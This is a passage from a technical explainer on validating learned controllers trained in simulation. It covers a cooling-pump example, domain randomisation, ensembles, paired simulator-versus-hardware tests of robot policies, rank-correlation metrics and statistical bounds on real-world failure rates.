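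Checking each variable separately against its logged range can miss combinations that were never logged. In the closed-loop log described earlier, the pump runs at a speed of 0.60 when the machine produces 90 kW of heat and at 0.80 when it produces 130 kW. A policy that runs the pump at 0.66 with 130 kW stays within the logged ranges for speed and heat, but the log contains nothing like that combination. The simulator predicts a machine temperature of 39.7 °C there, but no measurements support that figure. Separate checks can also miss patterns over time. The fish's flutter barely moves the tail, so a check on the tail's angle would have found nothing unusual.

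The check also has to be repeated on hardware, because it relies on the simulator to predict the policy's behavior. Maloney and colleagues deployed a constrained policy that kept 97% of its power below 4 Hz in simulation but only 62% on the real fish. Part of the drop came from a frequency limit that they had mistakenly set to 6 Hz instead of 4. Correcting for that raises the figure to 77%, but they can't explain the rest of the drop.

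### Countermeasures and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to prevent the controller from reaching the unmeasured region. The constrained fish policy set the parameters of a program that produces smooth, rhythmic strokes and cannot exceed a chosen frequency, rather than commanding the motor directly. For the pump, the equivalent would be a rule that blocks any speed or switching rate that nobody has tested. This restriction can reduce performance, since the best policy may lie outside the measured range. A softer restriction does not fully keep the controller within that range. When the team only smoothed the motor commands of an unconstrained policy, 93% of the power stayed in range while the fish swam forwards, but only 68% did when it reversed.

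**Randomised parameters.** In domain randomisation, every training episode uses a simulator with slightly different parameters, so a trick that depends on one exact value stops working. With $h$ fixed at 10, the slowest safe pump speed is 0.50. If $h$ may be anything from 8 to 12, the slowest safe constant speed rises to 0.625, as in the earlier proof. If power rises with the cube of speed, this nearly doubles electricity use. Ordinary domain randomisation also maximises an average, so a policy may let the few worst plants overheat to save electricity on the others. SPiDR and some related methods add a safety margin for this reason. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, argues that efforts to match real hardware can also hinder learning, because a policy that faces every real-world constraint from the start explores poorly.

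**Ensembles.** Several models trained on the same data tend to agree where data is plentiful and to differ where it is thin. The developer can subtract their disagreement from the reward:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\,\sigma_{\text{models}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{models}}$ is the spread of the predictions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Singh found that the spread of five predictors was good at ranking errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but far too small. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, when about 68% should. The spread therefore shows where the model is bad but not how bad, and somebody has to guess $\lambda$. In Singh's rebuilt simulator with this penalty, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. In a different simulator the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each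 episode immediately. Singh attributes part of that last failure to mistakes in how the simulator was trained. A deeper limit is that models built alike can agree and all be wrong, and the penalty is then zero where it is most needed.

**Adversarial disturbances.** During training, a second program can learn to disturb the plant in whatever way hurts the policy most, for example by adding up to 10 kW of heat at the worst moment. The policy becomes more cautious and robust to disturbances of the kind and size the developer allowed, but it gains no protection from other kinds of error, such as a solver that samples the pump every four seconds. Dann and colleagues instead search for the policies that expose the largest gap between simulator and plant, then improve the simulator there. In a small two-dimensional test, this cut the prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5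 to 2.2. On a cooling plant, this method would require collecting real data from policies chosen because the simulator is wrong about them, and operators may reasonably refuse to run those policies.

**A separate simulator for testing.** The switching policy would fail at once in a simulator with a different time step, and testing in a second simulator exposed Singh's falling robots. The developer has to keep the second simulator out of training and selection. If it is used to choose among 100 policies, the choice starts to depend on its errors. It also needs its own calibration because, as *Too Much of a Good Thing* notes, parameters fitted for one simulator may not suit another. It cannot reveal anything that both simulators leave out.

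The developer can train a policy, measure the plant under the operating conditions that policy reaches, correct the simulator and train again. Retraining may lead the policy into new conditions, so this can take several rounds. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar routine for data-centre cooling. Live measurements keep updating the digital twin, and candidate policies run in the twin and are checked by experts before they control any equipment. On a real cooling system, the routine saved up to 4.09% of the energy without breaching the service agreement.

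New data does not always make a simulator better for training, though. Singh adjusted the original walking model with data from the test physics and produced 18 versions, all of which predicted one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original. Policies trained in 13 of them could no longer walk. Checking whether a trusted policy still walked properly in each version was more useful. However, this check may only measure how much a version differs from the original, and a team with a new plant may have no trusted policy.

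### Randomisation as a substitute for validation

Domain randomisation has often worked in robotics, but it does not remove the need for validation. A policy that copes with thousands of different simulators might also cope with the real plant as one more variation.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that the ideal policy from randomised training achieves nearly as much reward as the best possible policy for the real plant. The total shortfall grows more slowly than the length of the episode, so the shortfall per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. But the proof assumes that the real plant is one of the simulated ones, and that the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly. The guarantee also concerns total reward, so it allows poor results early on, while the policy is still identifying the plant. A machine with a temperature limit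 may be damaged in that time.

In the pump example, a policy trained with $h$ between 8 and 12 runs the pump at 0.625. It fails if deposits have lowered the real $h$ to 7, because the machine then settles at 42.9 °C. If nobody randomised the water temperature during training, the policy also fails on the 26 °C hot day from earlier, when the machine settles at 42 °C even with $h$ at 10.

Missing physics is even harder to cover. In *PGDG* (2026), policies for a two-armed robot failed on hardware mainly because objects slipped. The real cardboard box deformed at its edges, while the simulated one was rigid. A wider range of friction values could imitate some of the lost grip, but not the change in the direction of the contact forces. Policies trained on more physically varied data still did better than the comparison policies on all four real tasks, but the added variation did not eliminate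 the slipping.

Randomisation can help even when the real system falls outside the randomised range, but the developer has no grounds for counting on it. Maloney and colleagues varied the fluid coefficients by 20% and the stiffness of a robotic fish's tail by 15%, but trained with a nearly ideal motor. When they measured the real motor afterwards, its position gain was 5.41, compared with 800 in the simulator. The fish still came within 5 cm of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed trials, probably because it kept correcting its course.

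Making the range very wide doesn't solve the problem, because if it reaches down to $h = 4$, no pump speed keeps the machine below 40 °C and training has no safe policy to find. Choosing where the range ends is therefore a claim about the plant. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) adjusts the range according to how well the policies perform on the real system, which requires measurements from that system. For the pump, a step test that placed $h$ between 8.5 and 9.5 would allow a speed of 0.59 instead of 0.625 and save about a sixth of the electricity. The operator could also use the test to detect whether $h$ had fallen to 7.

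## Whether simulated results predict real ones

A step test can show that the pump simulator has the right $h$. An operator choosing a controller also needs to know whether the simulator has predictive validity, meaning that controllers that do well in it do well on the plant. Engineers measure this by paired testing, in which they run the same controllers under matched conditions in the simulator and on hardware and compare the scores.

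### Running and scoring a paired test

For the pump, an engineer would choose several policies and a list of starting temperatures, heat loads and water temperatures, then run every policy through the whole list both in the simulator and on the plant. Both runs must use the same trained version of each policy and the same rule for counting violations. If the plant tests fall in a cool week and the simulated ones include hot days, the scores will differ even if the simulator is perfect. The engineer needs several policies because testing only one would show the gap between its simulated and real scores, but not whether higher simulated scores go with higher real ones.

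Let $S_i$ be the score of policy $i$ in the simulator and $R_i$ its score on the plant, with averages $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ over $n$ policies. The Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Spearman's rank correlation looks only at the order. If $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's rank in the simulator and its rank on the plant, and there are no ties, it is

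$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's measure treats swapping two nearly equal policies as just as bad as swapping a good one and a terrible one. For this reason Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j\; |R_i-R_j|\,v_{ij}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each policy contributes the worst swap it is involved in, weighted by how much the two policies really differ. Zero is the best possible value.

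Suppose three pump policies keep the machine below 40 °C on the following shares of test days, and an engineer has two simulators to choose from:

| | Plant | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Policy 2 | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Policy 3 | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| Pearson | | 0.96 | −0.23 |
| Spearman | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MMRV | | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Simulator X reverses the ranking of policies 1 and 2, which are almost equally good. Simulator Y ranks policy 3 above policy 2, a mistake that could lead the operator to choose a policy that is 60 percentage points worse. Spearman's correlation is the same for both simulators, but the other two measures differ.

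None of these measures shows whether simulated scores match real ones in absolute terms. Simulator X has a correlation of 0.96 even though it understates policy 1's score by 30 points. If three policies break the limit in 10, 20 and 40% of real runs and in 1, 2 and 4% of simulated ones, the correlation is 1, but every simulated rate is a tenth of the real one.

### Task success

Most published paired tests use robot arms, and most score task completion. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for two common robots, to test policies trained on real data. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, recoloured the simulated arm and tuned its motor control until it followed recorded movements. Over three kinds of task and six policy versions, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.924 and the MMRV averaged 0.056.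 Comparing a policy's actions with recorded demonstrations, a popular shortcut, gave a correlation of only 0.308.

SIMPLER also correctly predicted which of two policies would be more sensitive to a change in the real arm's appearance. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the arm's colour, succeeding in 0% of runs with the original colours and 29.3% with one of the adjusted versions. When Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again fell more than that of a policy that had done well in simulation.

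The high correlation is partly due to the choice of policies, though. Three of the six versions came from a single training run, taken at the start, 15% of the way through and at the end. A trained policy should outperform an untrained one in almost any simulator.

Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, give enough detail to see how much this matters. They ran six policies 50 times per task on a real arm and in SIMPLER scenes. These are the numbers of successes for opening and closing the same drawer:

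| Policy | Opening, simulated | Opening, real | Closing, simulated | Closing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 32 | 40 | 2 | 46 |
| Open-π0 | 34 | 24 | 24 | 45 |
| MiniVLA | 30 | 32 | 23 | 49 |
| SuSIE | 0 | 2 | 41 | 13 |
| Octo | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SuSIE-LL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts give a Pearson correlation between simulated and real results of 0.94 for opening the drawer but only 0.27 for closing it, with the same drawer, policies and number of runs. OpenVLA almost never closed the drawer in simulation but almost always did on the robot. SuSIE, the best policy in simulation, closed it in only 13 of 50 runs on the robot.

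The 0.94 comes almost entirely from the difference between the three policies that can open a drawer and the three that can't. Among the three that can, the simulated scores are nearly equal, and the policy with the highest simulated score has the lowest real score, so the simulator would not have helped an engineer choose between them.

The errors go in both directions, so no single correction factor would fix them. Open-π0 put a toy eggplant in a basket 45 times out of 50 in simulation and 7 times on the robot. When moving the eggplant from the basket to a sink, it succeeded 6 times in simulation and 47 times on the robot. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap affects policies differently. They built the drawer scene themselves from SIMPLER's instructions, so it may be less well tuned than SIMPLER's own scenes, but the basket task came with SIMPLER.

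They propose automating the real tests. A trained network judges whether each attempt succeeded, and another policy puts the objects back. The results correlated at 0.942 with tests that people ran by hand. The hardware can also introduce errors into a paired test. After about eight hours of continuous testing, the robot's motors overheated and the scores drifted, so the team now rests it for 20 minutes every six hours.

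A broader comparison came with *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements.) It covers five such policies, nine tabletop tasks and three simulators, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The tests changed the scene in four ways, and the Spearman correlation with the real ranking depended heavily on which:

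| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording of instruction | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.400 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed, but no better than chance when the lighting and colours changed. SIMPLER's average Pearson correlation was 0.402, compared with 0.924 in 2024. The two tests used different robots, tasks and policies, so a simulator's correlation in one paired test may not hold in the next.

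These figures are rough. Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those rankings reach a correlation of 0.7 or more, so a random ranking would do so about 12% of the time. Averaging over four kinds of change helps, but less than four separate experiments would, because the policies are the same each time. The real ranking is also uncertain, because each policy had only five real runs per task for each kind of change, or about 45 over the nine tasks. If two policies both succeed about half the time, the difference between their measured scores has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the order of policies with similar success rates.

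REALM also came closest to reproducing which changes hurt performance most. Both on the real robot and in REALM, unfamiliar objects did the most harm, followed by a new layout. In VLA-Arena, the new layout did by far the most harm. For someone looking for a policy's weak points, knowing which changes hurt most may be more useful than the ranking.

Training the policies briefly on data from REALM before testing them there raised the average rank correlation between simulated and real results from 0.700 to 0.875. This is plausible if some policies do badly in a simulator only because its images differ from the ones they were trained on. But the extra training changes the policy, so the test is no longer strictly paired if the robot will run the original version. Too much extra training also teaches a policy fixed movements and hides how well it copes with change.

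The highest correlations come from Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes. They tested policies without extra training and report a Pearson correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Their paired simulated and real results cover three of the benchmark's eight tasks: picking, opening and closing. The benchmark includes several generations of one policy family, and the newer ones are clearly better, so the range of ability was probably wide here too.

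A carefully built simulator can often separate strong policies from weak ones at a given task, but it is much less reliable for choosing between strong ones.

### Safety violations

A robot can knock over a glass and still complete its task, so *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored task success and safety separately, in simulation and on a real arm. Its experiment is therefore one of the few direct tests of whether simulated violation rates predict real ones.

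The experiments used three policies, π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6, and two tasks. In the clutter task, the arm has to remove an object from crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the cabinet task, it has to open a drawer without knocking anything over. In both simulation and reality, each policy attempted each task 30 times in the original scene and 30 times in changed scenes. Half of the changed-scene runs used a target that looked different, and the other half had the objects moved. This gives twelve combinations of policy, task and scene type, with 360 simulated and 360 real runs.

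Across the twelve combinations, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for the share of runs that were both successful and safe, and 0.09 for violation rates.

The counts show what happened. Each cell gives the number of runs with a violation, first out of 30 in simulation and then out of 30 on the robot:

| Task and scene | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
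| Clutter, original | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 |
| Cabinet, original | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 |

In the clutter task, the simulator produced no violations in 180 runs, while the robot produced 57. More simulated runs would not have helped. In the full benchmark, seven policies attempted clutter tasks 5,775 times in simulation without a violation.

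The cabinet task did produce simulated violations, but they predicted real ones no better. Across its six combinations alone, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.02. In the changed scenes, the simulated ranking of the three policies was the reverse of the real one. Changing the scene also reduced the total number of cabinet violations from 27 to 19 in simulation but increased it from 29 to 37 on the robot.

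With only twelve points, the 95% confidence interval for the violation correlation would run from about −0.5 to 0.6 even if the points were independent, so a moderate correlation is still possible. Under the same assumption, the interval for task success would be about 0.7 to 0.97. The points come from three policies and one real scene per task, so they are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger. Sampling error still cannot explain the difference between zero violations and 57.

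Several things probably contributed. The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. A program checked every simulated step against formal rules, while a human operator judged the real runs, so the same wobble may count as a topple in one setting and not the other. Whether a nudged cup falls over also depends on friction, its centre of mass and exactly where the gripper touches it, and simulators approximate contact poorly. Task success is less sensitive to small errors, since an arm can pick up the right object with its hand a centimetre off, though that error may be enough to tip over the cup next to it.

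Training may have made things worse, because Peng and colleagues trained the policies only on simulated demonstrations that the program judged safe. In such data, a movement that passes very close to a cup counts as safe as long as the simulated cup stays upright. This is a milder version of the problem with policies that exploit a simulator's errors. The policies had also trained on the same scenes used in the paired test, and 53 of the 57 real clutter violations occurred after the scene had changed.

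The correlation of 0.88 for safe success could easily mislead on its own. A policy that rarely finishes the task scores low on safe success both in simulation and on the robot, however safely it behaves, so the combined score mostly follows task success. In the changed clutter scenes, the simulator underestimated π0.5's task success and greatly overestimated its safety. The policy finished the task in 27 of 30 runs on the robot, compared with 18 in simulation, and broke the safety rules in 17 of the real runs.

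The simulator was still useful for finding out what can go wrong. GR00T N1.6 knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the robot. Someone who watched the simulated runs would have known to look for this failure on the robot, but not how often to expect it.

### A safety rate that hardly changed

A study of a wheeled robot seems to show the opposite. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to drive between pillars using a laser scanner, then ran it on a real Clearpath Jackal in a laboratory with the same layout. They report a safety rate of 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% over 500 real trials.

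This safety rate is not the share of trials without a collision. For each recorded moment of a run, He and colleagues:

1. assume that every input to the policy could be slightly wrong, and compute bounds on the actions that the policy might then choose;
2. pick nine actions from within those bounds;
3. use a simple model of the robot's wheels to predict where each action would take it during the next control step;
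4. count the moment as safe if none of the nine predicted movements hits anything.

The collision rate rose from 1.7% in simulation to 8.0% on the robot. The share of trials in which the robot reached its goal fell from 98.3% to 90.0%.

The safety rate did not reflect this because most of a run takes place well away from any pillar. Even in the real trials that ended in a collision, 91.0% of the moments counted as safe. Similarly, the pump with a power cut every ten minutes spends more than 99% of its time below 40 °C but still breaks the limit 144 times a day.

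He et al. attribute the lower success rate to harder physical conditions, including sensor noise and motor delays. Their check allows for a small sensor error, but the wheel model assumes that the robot carries out each command immediately, so a slow motor can cause a real collision without lowering the safety rate. They acknowledge that the check does not prove that the robot is safe in motion.

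So the two studies do not really conflict. Peng and colleagues compared counts of harmful events, while the 99.1% and 99.2% come from comparing the output of one calculation on two sets of recordings, with the same wheel model in both. The figures comparable to Peng and colleagues' counts are the collision rates, which differ by a factor of almost five. He and colleagues also drove a baseline policy on the real robot, but they report a real collision rate only for their own policy, so their results cannot show whether the simulator would rank several policies correctly by collision rate.

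### A stunt-driving policy outside its training conditions

A paired test covers only the conditions chosen for it. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) studied what happens when those conditions change, using a policy for the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180° and drives on forwards in the same direction of travel. The manoeuvre could help a car avoid a collision when braking is no longer enough.

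The policy, G-Maneuver, sets a schedule of steering, throttle and brake commands with conditions for moving from one phase to the next. Its reported success rate was 90.11%, on dry asphalt and from a single starting condition. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran it 1,152 times in the driving simulator CARLA, once for every combination of:

- four kinds of weather, with different road friction;
- four waiting times between placing the car in the scene and starting the manoeuvre;
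- four reverse speeds at which the policy begins to steer;
- three headings at which it begins to counter-steer;
- day or night, and three lengths of recording after the manoeuvre, none of which should matter.

A run counted as complete if the car turned by 180°, give or take 10°. A completed run was accepted if the car had also almost stopped rotating and sliding during the last half second. The policy completed 18.7% of all runs (215), and 16.9% of all runs (195) were accepted.

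The fall from 90.11% to 16.9% does not measure how the trained policy copes with new weather, because the test deliberately moved two controller settings, the reverse speed and the counter-steering heading, away from their trained values. Six of the twelve combinations of these settings produced no accepted runs. A quarter of all runs began half a second after the simulator had placed the car on the road, when it was probably still bouncing on its suspension, and none of those were accepted either. With the best combination, 54 of 96 runs were accepted, all of them among the 72 that began after a longer wait. The acceptance rate for those 72 runs, 75%, is a fairer comparison with the 90.11%, although picking the best of twelve combinations inflates it a little.

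The 1,152 runs also cover only 192 different physical conditions, with six runs each, because time of day and recording length made no difference, as intended. Foggy runs had the lowest acceptance rate, 4.9%, but the car was already rolling at the start of those runs, so the effect of fog can't be separated from the effect of the rolling start.

Regardless of any of this, the choice of score alone turned the worst setting into the best, with identical physics. The simulator's test software had its own, looser score, which counted the car's heading over the whole run, including after the manoeuvre, and allowed an error of 25°. By that score, the best setting was a reverse speed of 18 m/s with counter-steering at 105°, which succeeded 54.2% of the time. Under the stricter test, that setting failed every time because the car stopped turning at about 158° and only drifted the rest of the way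 afterwards.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues then carried out two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper in a car park:

| Indicator | Real run 1 | Real run 2 | Simulated average, accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rate of rotation | 40 °/s | 128 °/s | 150 °/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.6° | 1.9° | 0.25° |

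The paper concludes that three indicators carry over to the real car: the change of heading, the sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it is going) and, after allowing for speed, the rate of rotation. The heading matches well. The sideslip match, 87.6° on the car and about 85° in simulation, is weaker evidence because sideslip was calculated from the heading rather than measured directly. With the formula used, any car that turns through more than 90° will show a peak sideslip close to 90°.

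The rates of rotation also match only loosely. In the simulated runs under the original conditions, the car rotated at up to 208 °/s and reached 12.8 m/s, while the real car reached only 5.6 m/s. Scaling the simulated rotation rate down in proportion to speed gives about 91 °/s, more than twice the rate in one real run and well below the rate in the other.

The simulated forces do not match the real ones. In the runs under the original conditions, the simulated sideways acceleration reached about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. The simulated car also barely tilted, although a harder turn should tilt a car more. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. A claim that the car won't tip over depends on both sideways acceleration and tilt, so this simulator can't support it at present.

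The real runs used a low speed because the simulator predicted that the manoeuvre could succeed at that speed. This is a sensible precaution with a real car, but it means that nobody has checked whether the settings that fail in the simulator also fail on the road, so the 16.9% figure applies only to CARLA.

### From correlations to the four claims

A rough sandbox is enough to show that the training software works, so that claim needs none of this evidence. Paired tests support the claim that one controller is better than another when the score is task success and the difference is large. Support for the claim that one controller is safer than another is much weaker. In ManiGuard's cabinet task, the simulator ranked three policies by violations in two kinds of scene, and only two of the six pairwise comparisons held on the robot.

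The evidence so far is against treating a simulated violation rate as the real one. For the wheeled robot, the real rate was almost five times the simulated rate, and in the clutter task the simulated rate was zero. SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, uses paired runs to correct such a bias. Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real results cannot establish that a limit will never be broken.

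An operator who wants to rank controllers by safety should therefore run the paired test on violations, but a real violation can damage the machine. For the pump, the operator can set a temporary limit of 36 °C and count how often each policy crosses it in the simulator and on the plant. Crossing 36 °C does no harm and happens often enough to compare policies after a few days. The result carries over to 40 °C only if the simulator's errors are similar at both temperatures, so the operator should also check whether anything changes between them, such as a pump reaching its top speed.

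## From simulated runs to a bound on real failures

A developer can run a pump policy through 3,000 simulated summer days overnight and may find that none breaks the 40 °C limit. To support a claim about the real plant, such as "fewer than 1 day in 100 will break the limit", the developer also needs to know how far the plant can differ from the simulator. The developer has to either estimate that difference from hardware data or make an assumption about it.

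### What clean runs prove

Suppose the policy breaks the limit on a share $p$ of simulated days. The chance of $n$ clean days in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 3,000 days without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the daily failure rate. A policy with a higher rate would pass that test less than 5% of the time.

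Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use this reasoning to decide which policies to run on hardware. They require 99% confidence that a policy fails in at most 1% of simulated scenarios, which takes 459 runs without a failure. When a policy passes, they widen the range of starting states, retrain and test again. For a four-rotor drone, the final range was 224 times as large as the one they could certify mathematically. The final policies worked on a real drone and a real cart with a balancing pole, even in the wind from a large fan.

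Two of their earlier drone policies had passed the same check over a smaller range of starting states, but neither could complete a flight course in a second, more detailed simulator. The course may have taken the drones outside that range, and the physics had also changed. The certificate does not cover states outside the range or different physics.

The clutter task in ManiGuard is a more extreme case. It had no violations in 5,775 simulated runs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.05% on the violation rate by the rule of three. On the robot, 57 of 180 runs (32%) had a violation.

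### Thirty paired runs

Suppose the operator also runs the pump policy on the plant for 30 days and recreates each day in the simulator. For all 30 days, the simulator matches the plant on whether the limit was broken.

A real failure can happen in only two ways. Either the simulator fails on that day too, or the simulator and the plant disagree. Therefore

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{disagreement})$$

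The 3,000 clean simulated days bound the first term at 0.1%. The 30 agreeing pairs bound the second at $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or 9.5%. Adding the two gives a bound of 9.6% on real failures. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

Almost all of that total comes from the 30 pairs. A million simulated days without a failure would lower the total by only 0.1 percentage points, while one disagreement among the 30 pairs would raise the second term to 14.9%.

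Including the simulated days makes the claim weaker here. If the simulator never failed and the plant always matched it, the plant never failed either, so the operator can apply the rule of three directly to the 30 real days. This gives a bound of 9.5% with 95% confidence, while the joint bound would be 11.7% at the same confidence. Reaching a bound of 0.1% with real days alone would take about 3,000 days, or eight years.

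These figures also rest on several assumptions:

- **The days are independent and typical.** Thirty days in one cool month say little about August. Repeating one simulated day 3,000 times with the same random seed counts as one run.
- **The policy was fixed before the test.** Suppose a developer tests ten policies for 30 days each, and every one of them fails on 10% of days. The chance that at least one has a clean record is 35%.
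- **Both sides use the same definition of failure.** A simulator that reads the true temperature and a plant with a thermometer in a cool corner may agree for the wrong reason.
- **The plant stays the same.** Deposits in the pipes can make last year's 30 days irrelevant.

### Correcting the simulator's average

Simulation can reduce the number of real trials when failures are fairly common and the simulator predicts which trials will go badly. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference makes use of this. SureSim, the version in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, works as follows:

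1. Draw a large number of test conditions from those the policy will face.
2. Build a simulated copy of each and run the policy in all of them.
3. Pick $n$ of the conditions at random and run the policy there on the real robot too.
4. On these $n$ pairs, average the real score minus the simulated score. This average is called the rectifier.
5. Add the rectifier to the average simulated score.

In its simplest form, with $Y_i$ for the real scores, $f_i$ for the simulated ones and $N$ further conditions tested only in simulation, the estimate is

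$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j$$

For the pump, if the plant stays within the limit on 42 of 50 paired days (84%) and the simulator on 47 (94%), the rectifier is −10 percentage points. If the simulator stays within the limit on 92% of 1,000 further days, the estimate for the plant is 82%. This is slightly below the 84% measured on the plant because the simulator does better on the paired days than on the further days, which suggests that the paired days were a little easier than usual.

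A biased simulator does no harm here, since the rectifier removes the bias. What matters is how much $Y - f$ varies from trial to trial. If it varies less than $Y$ does, the simulator helps. When real and simulated scores vary equally and have correlation $\rho$,

$$\text{Var}(Y - f) = 2(1-\rho)\,\text{Var}(Y)$$

so the correlation has to be above 0.5. (This is the correlation over test conditions for one policy. The earlier correlations between simulated and real scores compared different policies.)

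SureSim's experiments used a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the tests measured how well it coped with other objects. The other was π0, trained further on seven objects. Each test combined 60 paired trials with several hundred or more extra simulated ones:

| Policy | Correlation | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|
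| Tomato policy | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows differ only in whether the tests included one difficult starting position. Performance from that position was worse both in simulation and on the robot, which accounted for the correlation. Among the three easier positions, the simulator could not predict which trials would go badly.

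Adding simulated trials soon stops helping, because the number of real trials limits how narrow the confidence interval can get. In the second experiment, which had 60 real trials, the interval had stopped shrinking by 500 extra simulated trials. For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated trials reduced the width of the interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. An interval that wide is useful for measuring a policy that often fails, but it is far too wide to support a claim that failures are rarer than 1%.

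SureSim's confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials if the extra simulated conditions come from the same distribution as the real ones. The hardware experiments did not quite meet this condition, because the extra objects came from public libraries of 3D models, after the researchers had removed types with no real counterpart. The stated 90% confidence therefore depends on the library objects being similar enough to the real toys.

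*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same estimator to scenes rebuilt from photographs. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) takes a different approach. Before each real trial, it uses a set of varied simulators to place a notional bet on whether the result will be above or below the average so far. The size of the bet becomes that trial's weight in the final average. Mahboob and colleagues prove that this weighted average beats a plain one exactly when the reduction in variance exceeds the square of the bias that the unequal weights introduce. The simulators can be quite unrealistic as long as the bets tend to be right, but the method still requires real trials.

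### Sampling rare failures

A policy that fails once in a thousand simulated runs needs many thousands of runs before anyone can measure its failure rate precisely. Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then giving each result a smaller weight. If condition $x$ has probability density $p(x)$ in reality and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimate is

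$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $\psi$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The cautious controller holds the pump at 0.90. Its machine starts at 31.1 °C and warms by 1.25 °C per second in a power cut, so a cut must last 7.1 seconds for the machine to exceed the limit. If the lengths of power cuts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second, the chance that a cut lasts that long is $e^{-7.1}$, or about 0.08%, and 1,000 ordinary simulated cuts will often contain no failure.

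If the developer instead draws cuts with a mean of 7.1 seconds, 37% of them break the limit. A cut that lasts exactly 7.1 seconds counts as 0.016 of a failure, and longer ones count as less. Estimating the failure rate to within about 10% takes a thousand of these cuts, compared with 130,000 ordinary ones.

This gain applies only to estimating the failure rate in the simulator. If the machine's heat capacity $C$ is 60 kJ per degree instead of 80, a 5.3-second power cut is enough to cause a failure, and the true failure rate is six times the simulated rate. If real power cuts last two seconds on average, it is 35 times the simulated rate. In both cases importance sampling would still return 0.08% with a small error bar, because neither mistake affects the calculation.

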